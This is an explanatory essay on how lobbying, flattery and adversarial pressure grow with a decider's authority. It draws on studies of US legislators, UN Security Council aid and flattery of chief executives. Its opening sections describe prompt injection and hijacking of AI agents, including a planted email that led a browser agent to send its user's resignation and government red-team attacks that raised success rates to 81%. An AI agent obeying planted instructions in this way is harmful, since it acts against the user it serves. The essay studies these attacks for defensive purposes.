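# Flattery, lobbying and adversarial pressure that grow with a decider's authority

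## How authority attracts pressure, and what it means to withstand it

People who control valuable decisions attract others who want to sway them. An official who awards road contracts gets compliments, dinner invitations and, in some places, cash from contractors. AI systems that act for people also attract attempts to sway them. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its browser assistant becomes "a higher-value target" as it does more for its user. In a demonstration, a planted email led the assistant to send its user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI had generated the email with an attack program it built to find such weaknesses before outsiders did.

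That remark contains two general claims. The first is that people try harder to sway decisions that are worth more, and the second is that a decider who was honest or robust when little was at stake may not remain so once somebody has a reason to attack. Both are plausible, but neither is obviously true of every decider.

### The terms

A decider is a person or an AI system whose judgment settles who gets something of value, such as a contract, a vote or a payment. Its authority is the range and value of the decisions it can make. The stakes are what an interested party gains if a decision goes its way. Pressure is the effort interested parties make to influence a decision by means other than the merits of the case, and researchers can measure it in money, attempts or time. Some pressure is ingratiation, which uses flattery, feigned agreement and favours to win a person's goodwill. Lobbying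 is only partly pressure, because a lobbyist may also offer good arguments. An outsider who knows how much was spent on lobbying can seldom tell how much of it paid for those arguments.

A language model is an AI system that learns from text and answers in text. It becomes an agent when software connects it to tools that let it send email, browse the web or pay a bill. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines agents more broadly, as programs that take "self-directed actions in service of a larger, externally-specified goal".

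Two kinds of attack on these systems recur. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection consists of instructions that someone plants in material the model reads, so that the model serves that person instead of its user. It is indirect when it arrives through a web page, file or email. NIST's glossary also counts some attacks by the user as prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the developer, and a prompt injection when an outsider works against the user. Their division is more useful here because it identifies the person with the motive.

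Prompt injection is possible because language models receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a fetched web page in one stream, with no separate channel for commands. A model can therefore follow a sentence in an email as if it were an instruction. NIST compares this to a decades-old database flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a command.

### Pressure, success and damage

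Calling a system "secure" or an official "incorruptible" conflates three quantities: how much pressure arrives, how likely one attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Terrorism analysts have long distinguished them as threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, found that the field's definitions of risk centre on those three. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) advised the US Department of Homeland Security to define the risk as expected annual consequences, which in the simplest case is the product of the three.

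An agent that gives way to pressure less often can still lose more money if it faces more attempts and loses more each time. Suppose one agent faces ten attempts a year to manipulate it, gives way to one in ten, and loses $1,000 each time. Its expected loss is $1,000 a year. Another gives way to only one attempt in a thousand, but because it controls larger sums, it faces 10,000 attempts a year and loses $100,000 each time. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, a thousand times the first agent's, although each attempt is a hundred times less likely to succeed.

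An average success rate can also hide how much harm different attacks on the same system would do. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI systems, reports trying five malicious tasks on an agent, with an average success rate of 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email away the user's five largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. The data theft seldom worked, but it would matter far more than the stray email. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was both easy and serious.

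The three quantities also change together, because attackers prefer deciders that are easy to influence and worth influencing. Two simple models show how their choice of target depends on the stakes.

### Rivals who compete for one decision

In economics, rent-seeking is spending to capture a gain that someone else hands out, rather than to produce anything. Gordon Tullock's standard model from 1980 treats such a competition as a lottery. Each rival spends what it likes, nobody gets the money back, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent.

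Let V be the value of the prize, x one rival's spending and X the spending of all the others. The rival expects to gain

V · x/(x + X) − x.

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by X/(x + X)². The rival should keep spending until that increase, multiplied by V, is worth exactly one dollar. If n equal rivals all reason this way, X is (n − 1)x, and each of them spends

x = (n − 1)V/n².

With a prize of $10 million, two rivals spend $2.5 million each. Neither gains by changing that amount, because if one spent $3.5 million or $1.5 million while the other stayed at $2.5 million, its expected profit would fall from $2.5 million to about $2.3 million. With five rivals, each spends only $1.6 million, but total spending rises from $5 million to $8 million. For n rivals and a prize worth V, total spending is (n − 1)V/n. It rises in proportion to V, so a decision worth ten times as much attracts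 ten times the money. For the rivals as a group, all this spending is wasted, since each would have had the same chance if nobody had spent anything.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, list the main ones: the prize is worth the same to everyone, each unit of effort costs as much as the last, and the rivals are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gain. The formula also leaves out the merits of the case and the chance of prison.

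The lottery above also leaves out the decider's own resistance, but a more general version can include it. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) study a contest in which the chance of winning depends on spending raised to a power R. A lower R represents a decider who is harder to sway with money; the lottery has R = 1. For values of R below 1, each rival spends R times the earlier figure, so at R = 0.5 the two rivals for a $10 million prize spend $1.25 million each. Greater authority therefore attracts more spending and greater resistance attracts less, so an official whose portfolio and reputation for honesty both grow might see no more lobbying than before.

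People in laboratory contests spend more than the formula predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of the lottery contest. Players overspent in 28 of them, and the median excess was 72%. Confusion and the pleasure of winning each explain some of this. In one experiment, Sheremeta offered players a final contest for a prize of zero, in which any spending was a pure loss, and more than 40% of them spent something. It seems that some pressure would arrive even when nothing is at stake. Chowdhury and Marini, working from the same data, found that overspending was greater in contests played only once, which suggests that a professional lobbyist would overspend less often than a student does.

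Outside the laboratory, by contrast, political spending falls far below what the formula predicts. In *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022) offer one way to reconcile the two findings. They suppose that each further dollar of prize matters less to the contestants than the one before, while the cost of effort does not shrink in the same way. In one of their examples, rivals divide the prize, and spending grows in proportion to the prize raised to a power less than one. If that power is one half, a prize 100 times larger attracts only ten times the spending. Compared with the formula, contestants then seem to overspend on small prizes and underspend on large ones, which is roughly the pattern researchers observe. On this account, pressure still rises with the stakes, but less than proportionally.

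### One attacker who can try again

A lobbying contest needs rivals. A thief who plants instructions in an email does not, and a different calculation applies. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, V the gain from success and c the cost of an attempt, including any punishment the attacker has reason to fear. The attempt pays as long as

p · V > c.

Suppose a planted email costs $1 to prepare and send. If the agent that reads it can approve refunds of $50, the attack must work at least once in 50 tries to break even. If the same agent can approve invoices of $50,000, one success in 50,000 tries is enough. The attack can therefore become profitable even though the agent is no easier to fool.

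The same condition applies to an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Such an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, at an expected cost of c/p, so the attack is worthwhile if c/p is below V. In this model, withstanding pressure means keeping c/p above the value of what the decider controls. A developer or employer can do this by lowering p, raising c, or giving the decider less to control. OpenAI writes of raising "the cost of exploitation", which corresponds to c/p, and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

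Low odds on each attempt give little comfort if attempts are cheap. When the attempts are independent, so that the failure of one says nothing about the next, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

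This arithmetic is why the software developer Simon Willison said that in application security "99% is a failing grade". An agent that blocks 99% of attempts has an even chance of letting at least one through by the 69th.

Real attempts, however, are rarely independent. An attack that fails once often fails for a reason that will still be there next time, so repetition then helps less than the formula predicts. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five tasks, average success rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have made success almost certain. Dependence can also favour the attacker, who may learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt. Measured success can therefore be lower or higher than the formula predicts.

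The two models also differ in how pressure grows with V. In the contest, spending rises steadily. In the other model, a lone attacker with fixed costs does nothing until p · V exceeds c. With many potential attackers, whose skills and costs differ, pressure rises gradually, because each increase in V brings in people for whom an attempt was not worthwhile before.

### Why a passed test can stop being informative

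The trouble with p is that someone has to estimate it, usually before the decider has much authority. The common method is a static test, a fixed list of attacks that its makers wrote before they knew the defence. The share of attacks that succeed is the attack success rate, which means little without the number of attempts allowed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence and the answers received so far.

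A fixed test is sound for most purposes because nobody chooses inputs to deceive the system. A program that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, will meet much the same handwriting tomorrow as today. Attackers do choose their inputs to deceive, and they discard the ones that fail. Nasr and colleagues point out that developers often use known attacks to build a defence and then test it on a fixed set of old attacks that worked against earlier models. A good score then shows only that the defence stops attacks people have already thought of. The paper argues that a defence should be judged by its performance against the strongest attacker, one who knows its design and has ample resources.

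CAISI measured the gap between known attacks and newly developed ones on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent carries out an ordinary request and meets planted instructions along the way. The new version resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then brought in a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before others do, with members from the UK AI Security Institute. The team developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for. The agent was the same throughout, and only the effort behind the attacks changed.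 The size of the increase may not hold for other models, since CAISI measured it on only one, which is now old.

Attackers put more effort into an agent that has more authority. Suppose an agent approves invoices of $50,000, and each attempt to cheat it costs $100 because the attacker has to register as a supplier. A static test puts p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, at 0.1%. An attacker would then spend $100,000 on average for each success, twice what it brings in, so the agent looks safe. Then someone spends $5,000 studying the agent and finds a wording that works half the time. Including the study, a single attempt costs $5,100 and brings in $25,000 on average. If the agent had handled only $50 refunds, nobody would have paid for the study, and the 0.1% figure might have stayed accurate for years. The test was accurate for the attacks it included, which were the ones people make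 when there is little to win.

Background checks on officials have a similar weakness. They cover years when the candidate may have had no influence worth buying, so a clean record from that time is weak evidence of how the candidate will respond to a first serious offer.

Two questions therefore apply to any decider, human or artificial. The first is whether pressure grew with the stakes. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, changes that researchers did not arrange but that separate cause from coincidence, as when a legislator loses a powerful seat and keeps everything else. The second is whether the resistance shown in earlier tests lasted. Answering it takes one record from before anyone had much reason to attack the decider and another from afterwards. The later record is usually less complete, because people who succeed in bribing a decider or slipping it hidden instructions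 try to keep that secret.

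## Money that follows powerful seats in Congress and on the UN Security Council

Campaign donations and foreign aid leave public records, so researchers can see who pays a politician or a government and when the payments change. Powerful people receive more than others, but that alone doesn't show that power attracts money. A capable, business-friendly legislator may impress both donors and party leaders, and would raise plenty of money even without a powerful seat.

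In *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2016) estimate that joining a committee raises a state legislator's donations from the industry the committee oversees by about 25%. They collected committee memberships for all 99 US state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014 and matched ten industries to the committees that oversee them, such as insurers to insurance committees. They then measured how donations changed when a legislator joined a committee, and subtracted the change over the same years among legislators who did not join. A plain comparison of members and non-members overstates the effect. Members received nearly four times as much from the matching industry as other legislators did, but most of that gap reflected who got the seats.

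Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effects of anything fixed about a person, such as charm or a business background, and of anything that affects everybody in a given year. It assumes that donations to the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Nobody can check this directly, but donations did move in parallel in the years before the future members joined, which makes the assumption more plausible.

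A lottery would provide even better evidence. When several new Democrats joined the same US House committee, a lottery set their order of seniority. Kellermann and Shepsle (2009) used those draws to study later careers in *Congressional Careers, Committee Assignments, and Seniority Randomization in the US House*. Most research on money, however, has to rely on seats that people gained or lost for reasons largely outside their control.

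### Losing a committee seat

Election defeats are one such reason. Parties hold committee places roughly in proportion to their seats in the chamber, so a party that loses many seats in Congress must also give up committee places. Suppose a party held 25 places on a committee and is now entitled to 18. If only three of its 25 members lost their elections, four of the others have to leave the committee. Political scientists call this committee exile. The exiles are still in Congress, with the same experience and opinions, but they have lost their say over certain industries.

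Powell and Grimmer (2016), in *Money in Exile*, found that industries under the committee's oversight then cut their donations to the exiles and gave instead to the committee's new members from the opposite party. Partisan donors, who care about which side wins elections, gave the exiles more.

That contrast rules out some simpler explanations. If the exiles had just stopped asking for money, partisan donations should have fallen too. If the industries had been supporting people who shared their views, they probably wouldn't have moved their money to the other party. Powell and Grimmer conclude that businesses want short-term access to influential legislators and at least expect their donations to affect policy.

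### Which seats attract the most money

In the state legislatures, the industries that changed their giving most in response to committee seats were mostly those that states regulate heavily. Fouirnaies and Hall estimate that a legislator who joins an insurance committee receives more than twice as much from insurers as before. A seat on a committee dealing with defence, which is mainly a federal matter, brought no extra money from defence firms. Industries with no business before a committee barely changed their giving to legislators who joined it.

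Interest groups seem to give more for a seat's usefulness to them than for its prestige. Seats on the Appropriations and Ways and Means committees, which handle budgets and taxes, are among the most sought after in a legislature, yet new members saw almost no increase in donations from interest groups. A seat on the Rules Committee, which controls procedure, raised donations by between a quarter and a third. In the US House, for example, that committee decides whether other members may amend a bill on the floor, which can determine the bill's final content. Fouirnaies and Hall leave open the possibilities that a budget committee gives its individual members little power or gives them power that interest groups can't use.

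They also looked at the power to decide who sits on which committee. Its effect is hard to isolate because a Speaker or majority leader who has this power usually has several others. But states differ in who holds it, and they sometimes change the rules. In the Rhode Island senate, the majority leader made the assignments until 2003, and the senate's president took over in 2004. With leadership posts held constant, the power to assign seats raised a legislator's donations by roughly half.

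The effect of this power is easiest to isolate in the 17 cases where a leader kept the same post but gained or lost it. Donations rose about fivefold on average for those who gained it and fell by about half for those who lost it. But once Fouirnaies and Hall allowed for general trends, the estimated effect shrank to about a third, and with so few cases it could be due to chance. The larger comparison across states is the stronger evidence.

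After states introduced term limits, interest groups stopped giving extra to the officials who assign committee seats but kept giving to members of the relevant committees. Donors seem to have considered how long each official would remain useful, since influence over committee assignments takes time to produce results, while a sitting member can help with a bill this year.

Fouirnaies (2017), in *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?*, studied leaders more closely. The data cover 45,639 legislator sessions (one legislator in one legislative session) between 1988 and 2012. Fouirnaies counted only donations from firms and industry groups, not those from individuals, unions or ideological donors. The average legislator received 1.34% of these donations in the chamber. The table shows how many percentage points each promotion added to that share.

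| New position | Added share of the chamber's industry donations |
|---|---|
| Committee chair | 0.17 points |
| Party leader | 0.87 points |
| Speaker or presiding officer | 1.75 points |
| Speaker with the weakest formal powers | 1.36 points |
| Speaker with the strongest formal powers | 2.6 points |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis of lower chambers, which scores Speakers on powers such as control over committee appointments and the referral of bills. Of the studies in this research, it comes closest to directly measuring how donations rise with authority. However, states did not assign these powers at random, and the difference between strong and weak Speakers is barely statistically significant.

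Fouirnaies also checked whether donors single out the chair who oversees them. Before promotion, the average future chair received about 2% of donations from the industry they would go on to oversee and 1.5% of those from other industries. After promotion, the shares were 3.3% and 1.8%. Energy, transport, finance and health firms all favoured their own chair and showed little interest in other industries' chairs.

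The premium for party leaders almost tripled between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. This may be because leaders became more powerful or because donors came to think them easier to sway, but donation records can't show which.

### A vote on the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. Five countries sit on it permanently and can veto its decisions. Ten others serve two-year terms and may not stand for immediate re-election, so each leaves when its term ends, however skilful its diplomats are. A resolution needs nine votes, so at least four of the rotating members must support it.

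Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid that developing countries received while they were on the council with what the same countries received at other times. US aid, which they followed from 1946 to 2001, was 59% higher during a term. Aid from UN agencies was 8% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. For a typical member, the increases were about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN.

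A sharper test compares years when a council vote mattered more with years when it mattered less. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they can't time their terms to coincide with a crisis. Cameroon and Angola, for example, could not have known they would be members when the United States sought support for invading Iraq. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the council. Members received essentially no extra US aid in the years with the least coverage. In the years with the most, US aid rose by nearly 170% (about $45 million) and UN aid by 53% (about $8 million).

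The timing also suggests that aid follows the seat. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country won election to the council. US aid rose in the election year, stayed high through the term, and then fell close to its old level. UN aid took a year longer to fall. If membership had drawn attention to a country's poverty, some of the increase should have lasted. If the country's influence had been growing for other reasons, its aid should have risen before the election. Among the UN agencies, the increase was clearest at UNICEF, the children's fund, where every director since 1947 had been American. UNICEF gave council members 63% more in important years.

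The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Many countries received no US aid in some years, and percentage estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat those years. When Kuziemko and Werker left them out, the gain in important years fell from about 170% to about 40%. In the same estimate, members that served in quiet years received about 40% less than usual, which vote-buying does not explain. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues used a different measure of aid and data up to 2015, and found that membership raised US aid by only about 18%, with a fair chance of no effect.

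A rotating member's vote on the Security Council can be worth a lot to other governments even when a resolution would pass without it, because they also want the appearance of broad support. One standard index of voting power gives each rotating member less than 0.2% of the council's total, because rotating members have no veto, but the index measures only a vote's chance of deciding the outcome. Dreher and colleagues cite research in which a unanimous resolution raised US public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

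### Why there is so little money in politics

Donations and aid respond to power, but the sums are small. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) puts total US campaign spending at roughly $22 billion in one recent election cycle. The federal government spends about $6 trillion a year. In the contest formula, rivals together spend at least half the value of the prize. Donors competing for just 1% of two years' federal spending, or $120 billion, would therefore spend at least $60 billion. Many rich donors give less than the law allows. In 1997 and 1998, the average senior manager at a sample of large US companies gave about $7,500, when the limit was $25,000.

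Economists call this the Tullock paradox, after the economist who devised the formula. One explanation is that donations buy very little, and people give for much the same reasons that they support a football club. Campaign money would then be a poor measure of pressure. Another is that a threat can replace a payment. An interest group that credibly threatens to fund a politician's opponent may never have to spend the money. Aid can work the same way. The United States cut aid to Yemen after it refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq. Such pressure leaves little trace in financial records unless the target resists.

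Battaglini and colleagues propose that most of what major donors provide never appears in donation records. A donor can introduce a candidate to wealthy friends, give through groups that don't have to name their funders, or improve the candidate's standing. If so, a recorded donation is mainly a sign that the donor and candidate have a relationship. Flattery, which costs almost nothing, would also go unrecorded.

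To test this, they identified the 1,000 largest donors in each election cycle and found 278 deaths among them. They then followed the US House candidates whom those donors had supported between 2008 and 2018. Deaths are useful here because neither the donor nor the candidate chooses when the relationship ends.

Battaglini and colleagues found that the death of a top donor cut a candidate's chance of winning later elections by about 2.8 percentage points, and by more in close races. The size of the donor's own contributions did not explain the drop. The effect was larger for prominent donors, and donations from other people also changed. They found no clear effect from the deaths of donors who lived in the same state as a candidate, or had similar economic interests, but had never given to that candidate.

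Those results show that donors are worth more to candidates than the money they give. It is harder to establish whether donors get something in return. After a donor died, the legislators voted more closely with their party and sponsored bills on a narrower range of subjects, as one would expect if donors had been drawing them towards other concerns. But a legislator who has just lost a powerful supporter may also stay closer to the party for protection. About half of the legislators had sponsored bills with provisions relevant to a company their donor owned, and roughly three-quarters of those legislators stopped after the donor died. Some of them would have stopped anyway, since legislators change subjects from one Congress to the next.

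The study partly explains the paradox, but it doesn't estimate the missing money, so nobody knows whether hidden support closes the gap. If recorded donations are only a small part of what donors do, the results on committee seats may still show correctly which officials attract attention but give a poor idea of how much they attract.

### What donors get in return

Donors might give to powerful people and still get nothing in return. The best evidence that they do get something concerns access, the chance to make their case to someone with influence.

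Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment in 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 House offices to ask for a meeting with about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It described the visitors as "local campaign donors" to a random third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest. It did not claim that the visitors had given money to the office's own legislator.

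Offices were about equally likely to offer donors and constituents some kind of meeting (52% and 57%), but donors were more likely to meet senior people. Donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5% of cases, compared with 2.4% for constituents. They met senior staff of any kind in 18.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for constituents.

The 12.5% is eight offices out of 64, and the 2.4% is three out of 127. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but with counts this small the true ratio could be well above or below five to one. Some offices may also have read the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. Even so, the experiment avoids the main weakness of the donation studies, because an office's existing sympathies could not affect which email it received.

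Access does not necessarily change a legislator's decision. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that nine is too few to show whether the meetings made any difference.

Researchers have often searched voting records for officials who gave way to pressure. Fouirnaies quotes a 2003 review by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, which found that in about three out of four tests donations had no clear effect on legislators' votes or were associated with less support for the donor's side. Fouirnaies suggests that influence may come earlier, when a few leaders decide which bills reach a vote. If a chair quietly drops a bill, there is no vote to study. Donors' preference for Speakers and Rules Committee members fits this idea, but it is evidence of what donors believe,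 which could be wrong.

The same problem affects research on the Security Council. Kuziemko and Werker did not test whether aid changed votes. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and governments seldom call a vote that they expect to lose. The 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote.

Dreher and colleagues collected every member's vote on 2,530 council decisions between 1946 and 2015, including resolutions that failed. They compared members that voted with the United States every time in a given year with members that disagreed at least once. Those that always voted with the United States received about 42% more US aid than usual, and about 51% more in loans from both the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where the United States has the largest share of votes. Members that disagreed saw no clear increase.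 For World Bank loans, however, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Friendly countries might vote with the United States and also receive more aid, without either causing the other. Dreher and colleagues therefore controlled for how each country voted in the UN General Assembly, where all members have a vote. The increase in US aid fell to about a third but did not disappear. So the money goes to members that vote with the United States, which looks more like a trade than a general reward for holding a seat. The finding is still an association, and some of those countries would surely have voted the same way without the extra aid.

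Allies tended to receive aid directly from the United States, while less friendly countries received loans through the two international lenders, which US voters are less likely to notice. One of the paper's examples is Ecuador, which joined the council in 1991 under a president who opposed many US policies. Its US aid fell, but World Bank lending to it rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, just before it joined, and was still $173 million in 1991. A count of direct aid alone would miss this support. Ecuador voted for the US position on 12 resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two.

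Insurance is a harder test of whether money changes policy, because US states regulate insurers and researchers can measure how well the industry does in each state. In *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?*, Fouirnaies and Fowler (2022) studied changes in state campaign finance laws, some of which sharply restrict what companies may give. If donations bought favourable treatment, insurers should do worse after a state tightens its rules and better after it relaxes them. Fouirnaies and Fowler found little sign of either. Insurers are among the donors that react most strongly to committee seats, so an industry that pursues powerful legislators especially hard seems to gain little from it. This may be because insurers find other ways to exert influence when the law blocks donations.

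Studies of share prices support the same conclusion. If investors expect a company to benefit when a politician it funded wins office, its shares should rise after the election relative to those of companies that backed the loser. Kellogg Insight (2017) describes this reasoning, and a research brief from the Cato Institute reports that firms do not, on average, benefit when a candidate they funded wins. This is strong evidence against large, predictable favours, but weaker evidence against smaller ones or those a company can obtain by donating to the winner after the election.

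An average across all officials can also hide a large effect that donations may have on a few of them. Wen, in *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking*, studied US health insurers that run public insurance programmes for the states and the federal government. In states that already had a reputation for corruption, judging by news coverage, insurers that gave more to state officials received higher premiums from these programmes. Wen describes this as possible pay-to-play. The comparison is less secure than one based on a change in the law, but it is compatible with the null result for the industry as a whole.

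## Flattery of chief executives

Flattery leaves no public record, so researchers have to measure it by asking people how often they flatter. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed thousands of managers and directors of US companies. They then followed the chief executives whom these people might have flattered, to see how their companies performed and whether they kept their jobs. The results suggest that praise can damage decisions in which the flatterers have no particular interest.

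### Who gets the most flattery

Park and colleagues randomly chose 1,350 US public companies with annual sales above $100 million and surveyed their chief executives in January 2001. All of the executives had held the job for at least a year, and 572 replied. The researchers also surveyed 7,683 people who had opportunities to flatter those executives. These were outside directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it, and senior managers the executive had recently talked with. About 41% replied. The study had 451 chief executives after excluding those who left within three years and those with too few replies from directors.

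Respondents reported that in the past 12 months they had slightly exaggerated the executive's insight on strategy in a compliment an average of 3.64 times. They had agreed with the executive about strategy without fully sharing the opinion an average of 3.31 times. The survey went to about 13 people for each executive who replied, so a typical executive may have heard an exaggerated compliment almost every week.

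Respondents may not accurately remember how often they complimented an executive, or may not admit it. But the executives separately reported how often the same people had complimented them, and the two sets of counts agreed closely. Respondents' ratings of each executive's judgement and leadership had almost no relation to how much flattery the executive received, so the compliments were not just a sign of real admiration.

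Social status mattered more. Park and colleagues measured it by an executive's seats on corporate and nonprofit boards, the stock ratings of the companies where the executive was an outside director, education at prestigious universities, and membership of exclusive clubs. The correlation between status and flattery was 0.31 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so status accounted for about a tenth of the variation in flattery between executives. The relation was stronger when the people around the executive had low status and so had more to gain.

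In earlier studies, Westphal and Stern found that managers and directors who flattered a chief executive were more likely to get that executive's recommendation for a seat on another company's board. Boards often ask prominent executives to suggest new directors, and give those suggestions extra weight.

Status differs from authority, however. The chief executive of a larger company controls more money and jobs, but company size had almost no relation to flattery in this sample. This may be because most potential flatterers did not work under the executive. They had little to gain from the company's budget and a lot to gain from the executive's connections. Similarly, donors gave more to state legislators whose seats could help them than to those on powerful budget committees.

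### From praise to dismissal

Park and colleagues draw on psychological research to explain why experienced executives believe exaggerated compliments. People easily recognise flattery when someone else is the target, but are less suspicious of praise for themselves. They tend to search their memories for past successes that confirm it. Praise is also more convincing when it comes from a fellow executive, who seems qualified to judge, or when several people have said the same thing. Flattery can also be subtle. One manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading a company through a difficult period, without mentioning that industry conditions had improved at the same time.

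The first effect of this praise is overconfidence. Park et al. measured it by comparing executives' ratings of their own strategic judgement and leadership with their colleagues' ratings. Executives who received more flattery tended to overrate themselves more, with a correlation of 0.24. The results did not change when the researchers controlled for earlier overconfidence, using data from a year before on 313 executives, so it is unlikely that flatterers were simply choosing people who already thought highly of themselves.

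An executive who is overconfident about a strategy can blame poor results on a weak market, or on subordinates who carried it out badly, and see no reason to change course. The researchers tracked each company's spending on advertising, research, equipment and overheads, as well as its debt and the range of markets it sold to. When a company was doing worse than its competitors, a more overconfident chief executive made fewer changes in these areas over the next two years. Companies that changed less tended to perform worse two years later.

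Persistent poor results make boards more likely to dismiss the chief executive, especially one who seems to have done nothing about them. Among companies whose performance was at least one standard deviation below average, which is roughly the worst sixth, Park and colleagues estimate that flattering the chief executive one standard deviation more than average ultimately raised the chance of dismissal by 64%. This is a relative increase, so if 10 out of 100 such executives would otherwise have lost their jobs, the estimate implies that about 16 would.

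The 64% estimate is much less certain than the estimates for the earlier steps, because it depends on every step between a compliment and a dismissal. Its reported standard error is large enough that the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

Park and colleagues counted how often executives heard negative information from coworkers about the company's performance, its competitors and the progress of its strategy. Executives who received a lot of flattery heard about as much bad news as the others but were less likely to act on it, so flattery did not seem to work by keeping bad news from them. Favourable press coverage also seemed to discourage changes of strategy, but that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for flattery. Executives who got good press also got more compliments from coworkers, and it seems to have been the compliments that discouraged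 change.

A bribe is usually meant to buy a particular decision. The flatterers in this study probably wanted goodwill or a board seat, and few had any reason to want the company to keep a failing strategy. An audit of the favours an executive granted would therefore miss much of the damage.

### What a survey can show about cause

The order of events supports this account. Park and colleagues measured status in the year before the flattery, and the flattery before the changes in strategy. The results and dismissals came after that, so they cannot have caused the earlier flattery. The researchers also controlled for many other differences between executives, including how much flattery they had received before, how independent their boards were and how narcissistic they seemed.

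Even if the flattery comes before the delay in changing strategy, both may have a common cause. Suppose some executives make it obvious that they dislike disagreement. Colleagues may flatter them more, and they may also be slow to change strategy, even if the compliments have no effect. Statistical controls for narcissism help only to the extent that they capture this dislike of disagreement.

The evidence on this point is stronger for Congress, where committee exile separated members from their seats. No similar event separated these chief executives from their status. A comparable study might check whether colleagues stopped flattering executives who lost prestigious board seats because of a merger between other companies.

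Colleagues' low opinion of an executive could also raise both measured flattery and measured overconfidence, even if flattery had no effect. It would make more of their compliments count as exaggerated, and it would widen the gap between their ratings and the executive's own, which the study used to measure overconfidence. But if this explained the result, executives with low ratings should have received more flattery, and they did not.

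The study also covers only US companies between 2001 and 2007. Because it leaves out executives who departed within three years of the survey, it can't show whether flattery leads to quick dismissals. It provides good evidence that prominent executives receive more insincere praise, but weaker evidence that the praise leads to some of them losing their jobs.

### Resentful flatterers and sceptical onlookers

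Flattery may also affect the people who use it. Keeves, Westphal and McDonald (2017), in *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife*, found that top managers who ingratiated themselves more with their chief executive tended to resent the executive more. Resentful managers were more likely to criticise the executive to journalists. An executive who believes the praise may therefore overestimate the loyalty of the people giving it. But this was another survey, and some managers may flatter a boss to hide resentment they already feel.

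Experiments provide clearer evidence about how people judge leaders who do favours for flatterers. *Too Naïve to Lead*, by Rogers, Sezer and Klein, reports 13 studies with 4,612 participants in total. Observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They then thought the leader less competent and the organisation less fair, and felt less committed to the leader. The effect on how warm the leader seemed was mixed. Observers who did not know the leader sometimes took the favour as a sign of generosity, but established leaders got no such benefit.

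These experiments concern a leader's reputation and don't show whether flattery made the leader's decisions worse. A leader might see through the flattery, grant the favour for some other reason, and still look naive. Looking naive could itself matter, because people who think a leader is easily flattered have a reason to try flattery.

The Renaissance writer Niccolò Machiavelli argues in chapter 23 of *The Prince* that a ruler can discourage flattery by showing that the truth does not offend him, but that people will lose respect for him if everyone may speak frankly. He therefore recommends that the ruler choose a few wise advisers and let only them speak freely, and only on the subjects he asks about. Machiavelli admits that this won't help a ruler who lacks wisdom, since such a ruler can't tell good advice from bad.

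That flaw is serious if Park and colleagues are right, because flattery weakens the judgement that the remedy relies on. The executives in their study already heard bad news, so more of it might not have helped. The choice of advisers may still matter, since executives who more often asked for advice from people who were not their friends, or whose professional backgrounds differed from their own, made larger changes to their strategies.

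### Whether praise moves language models

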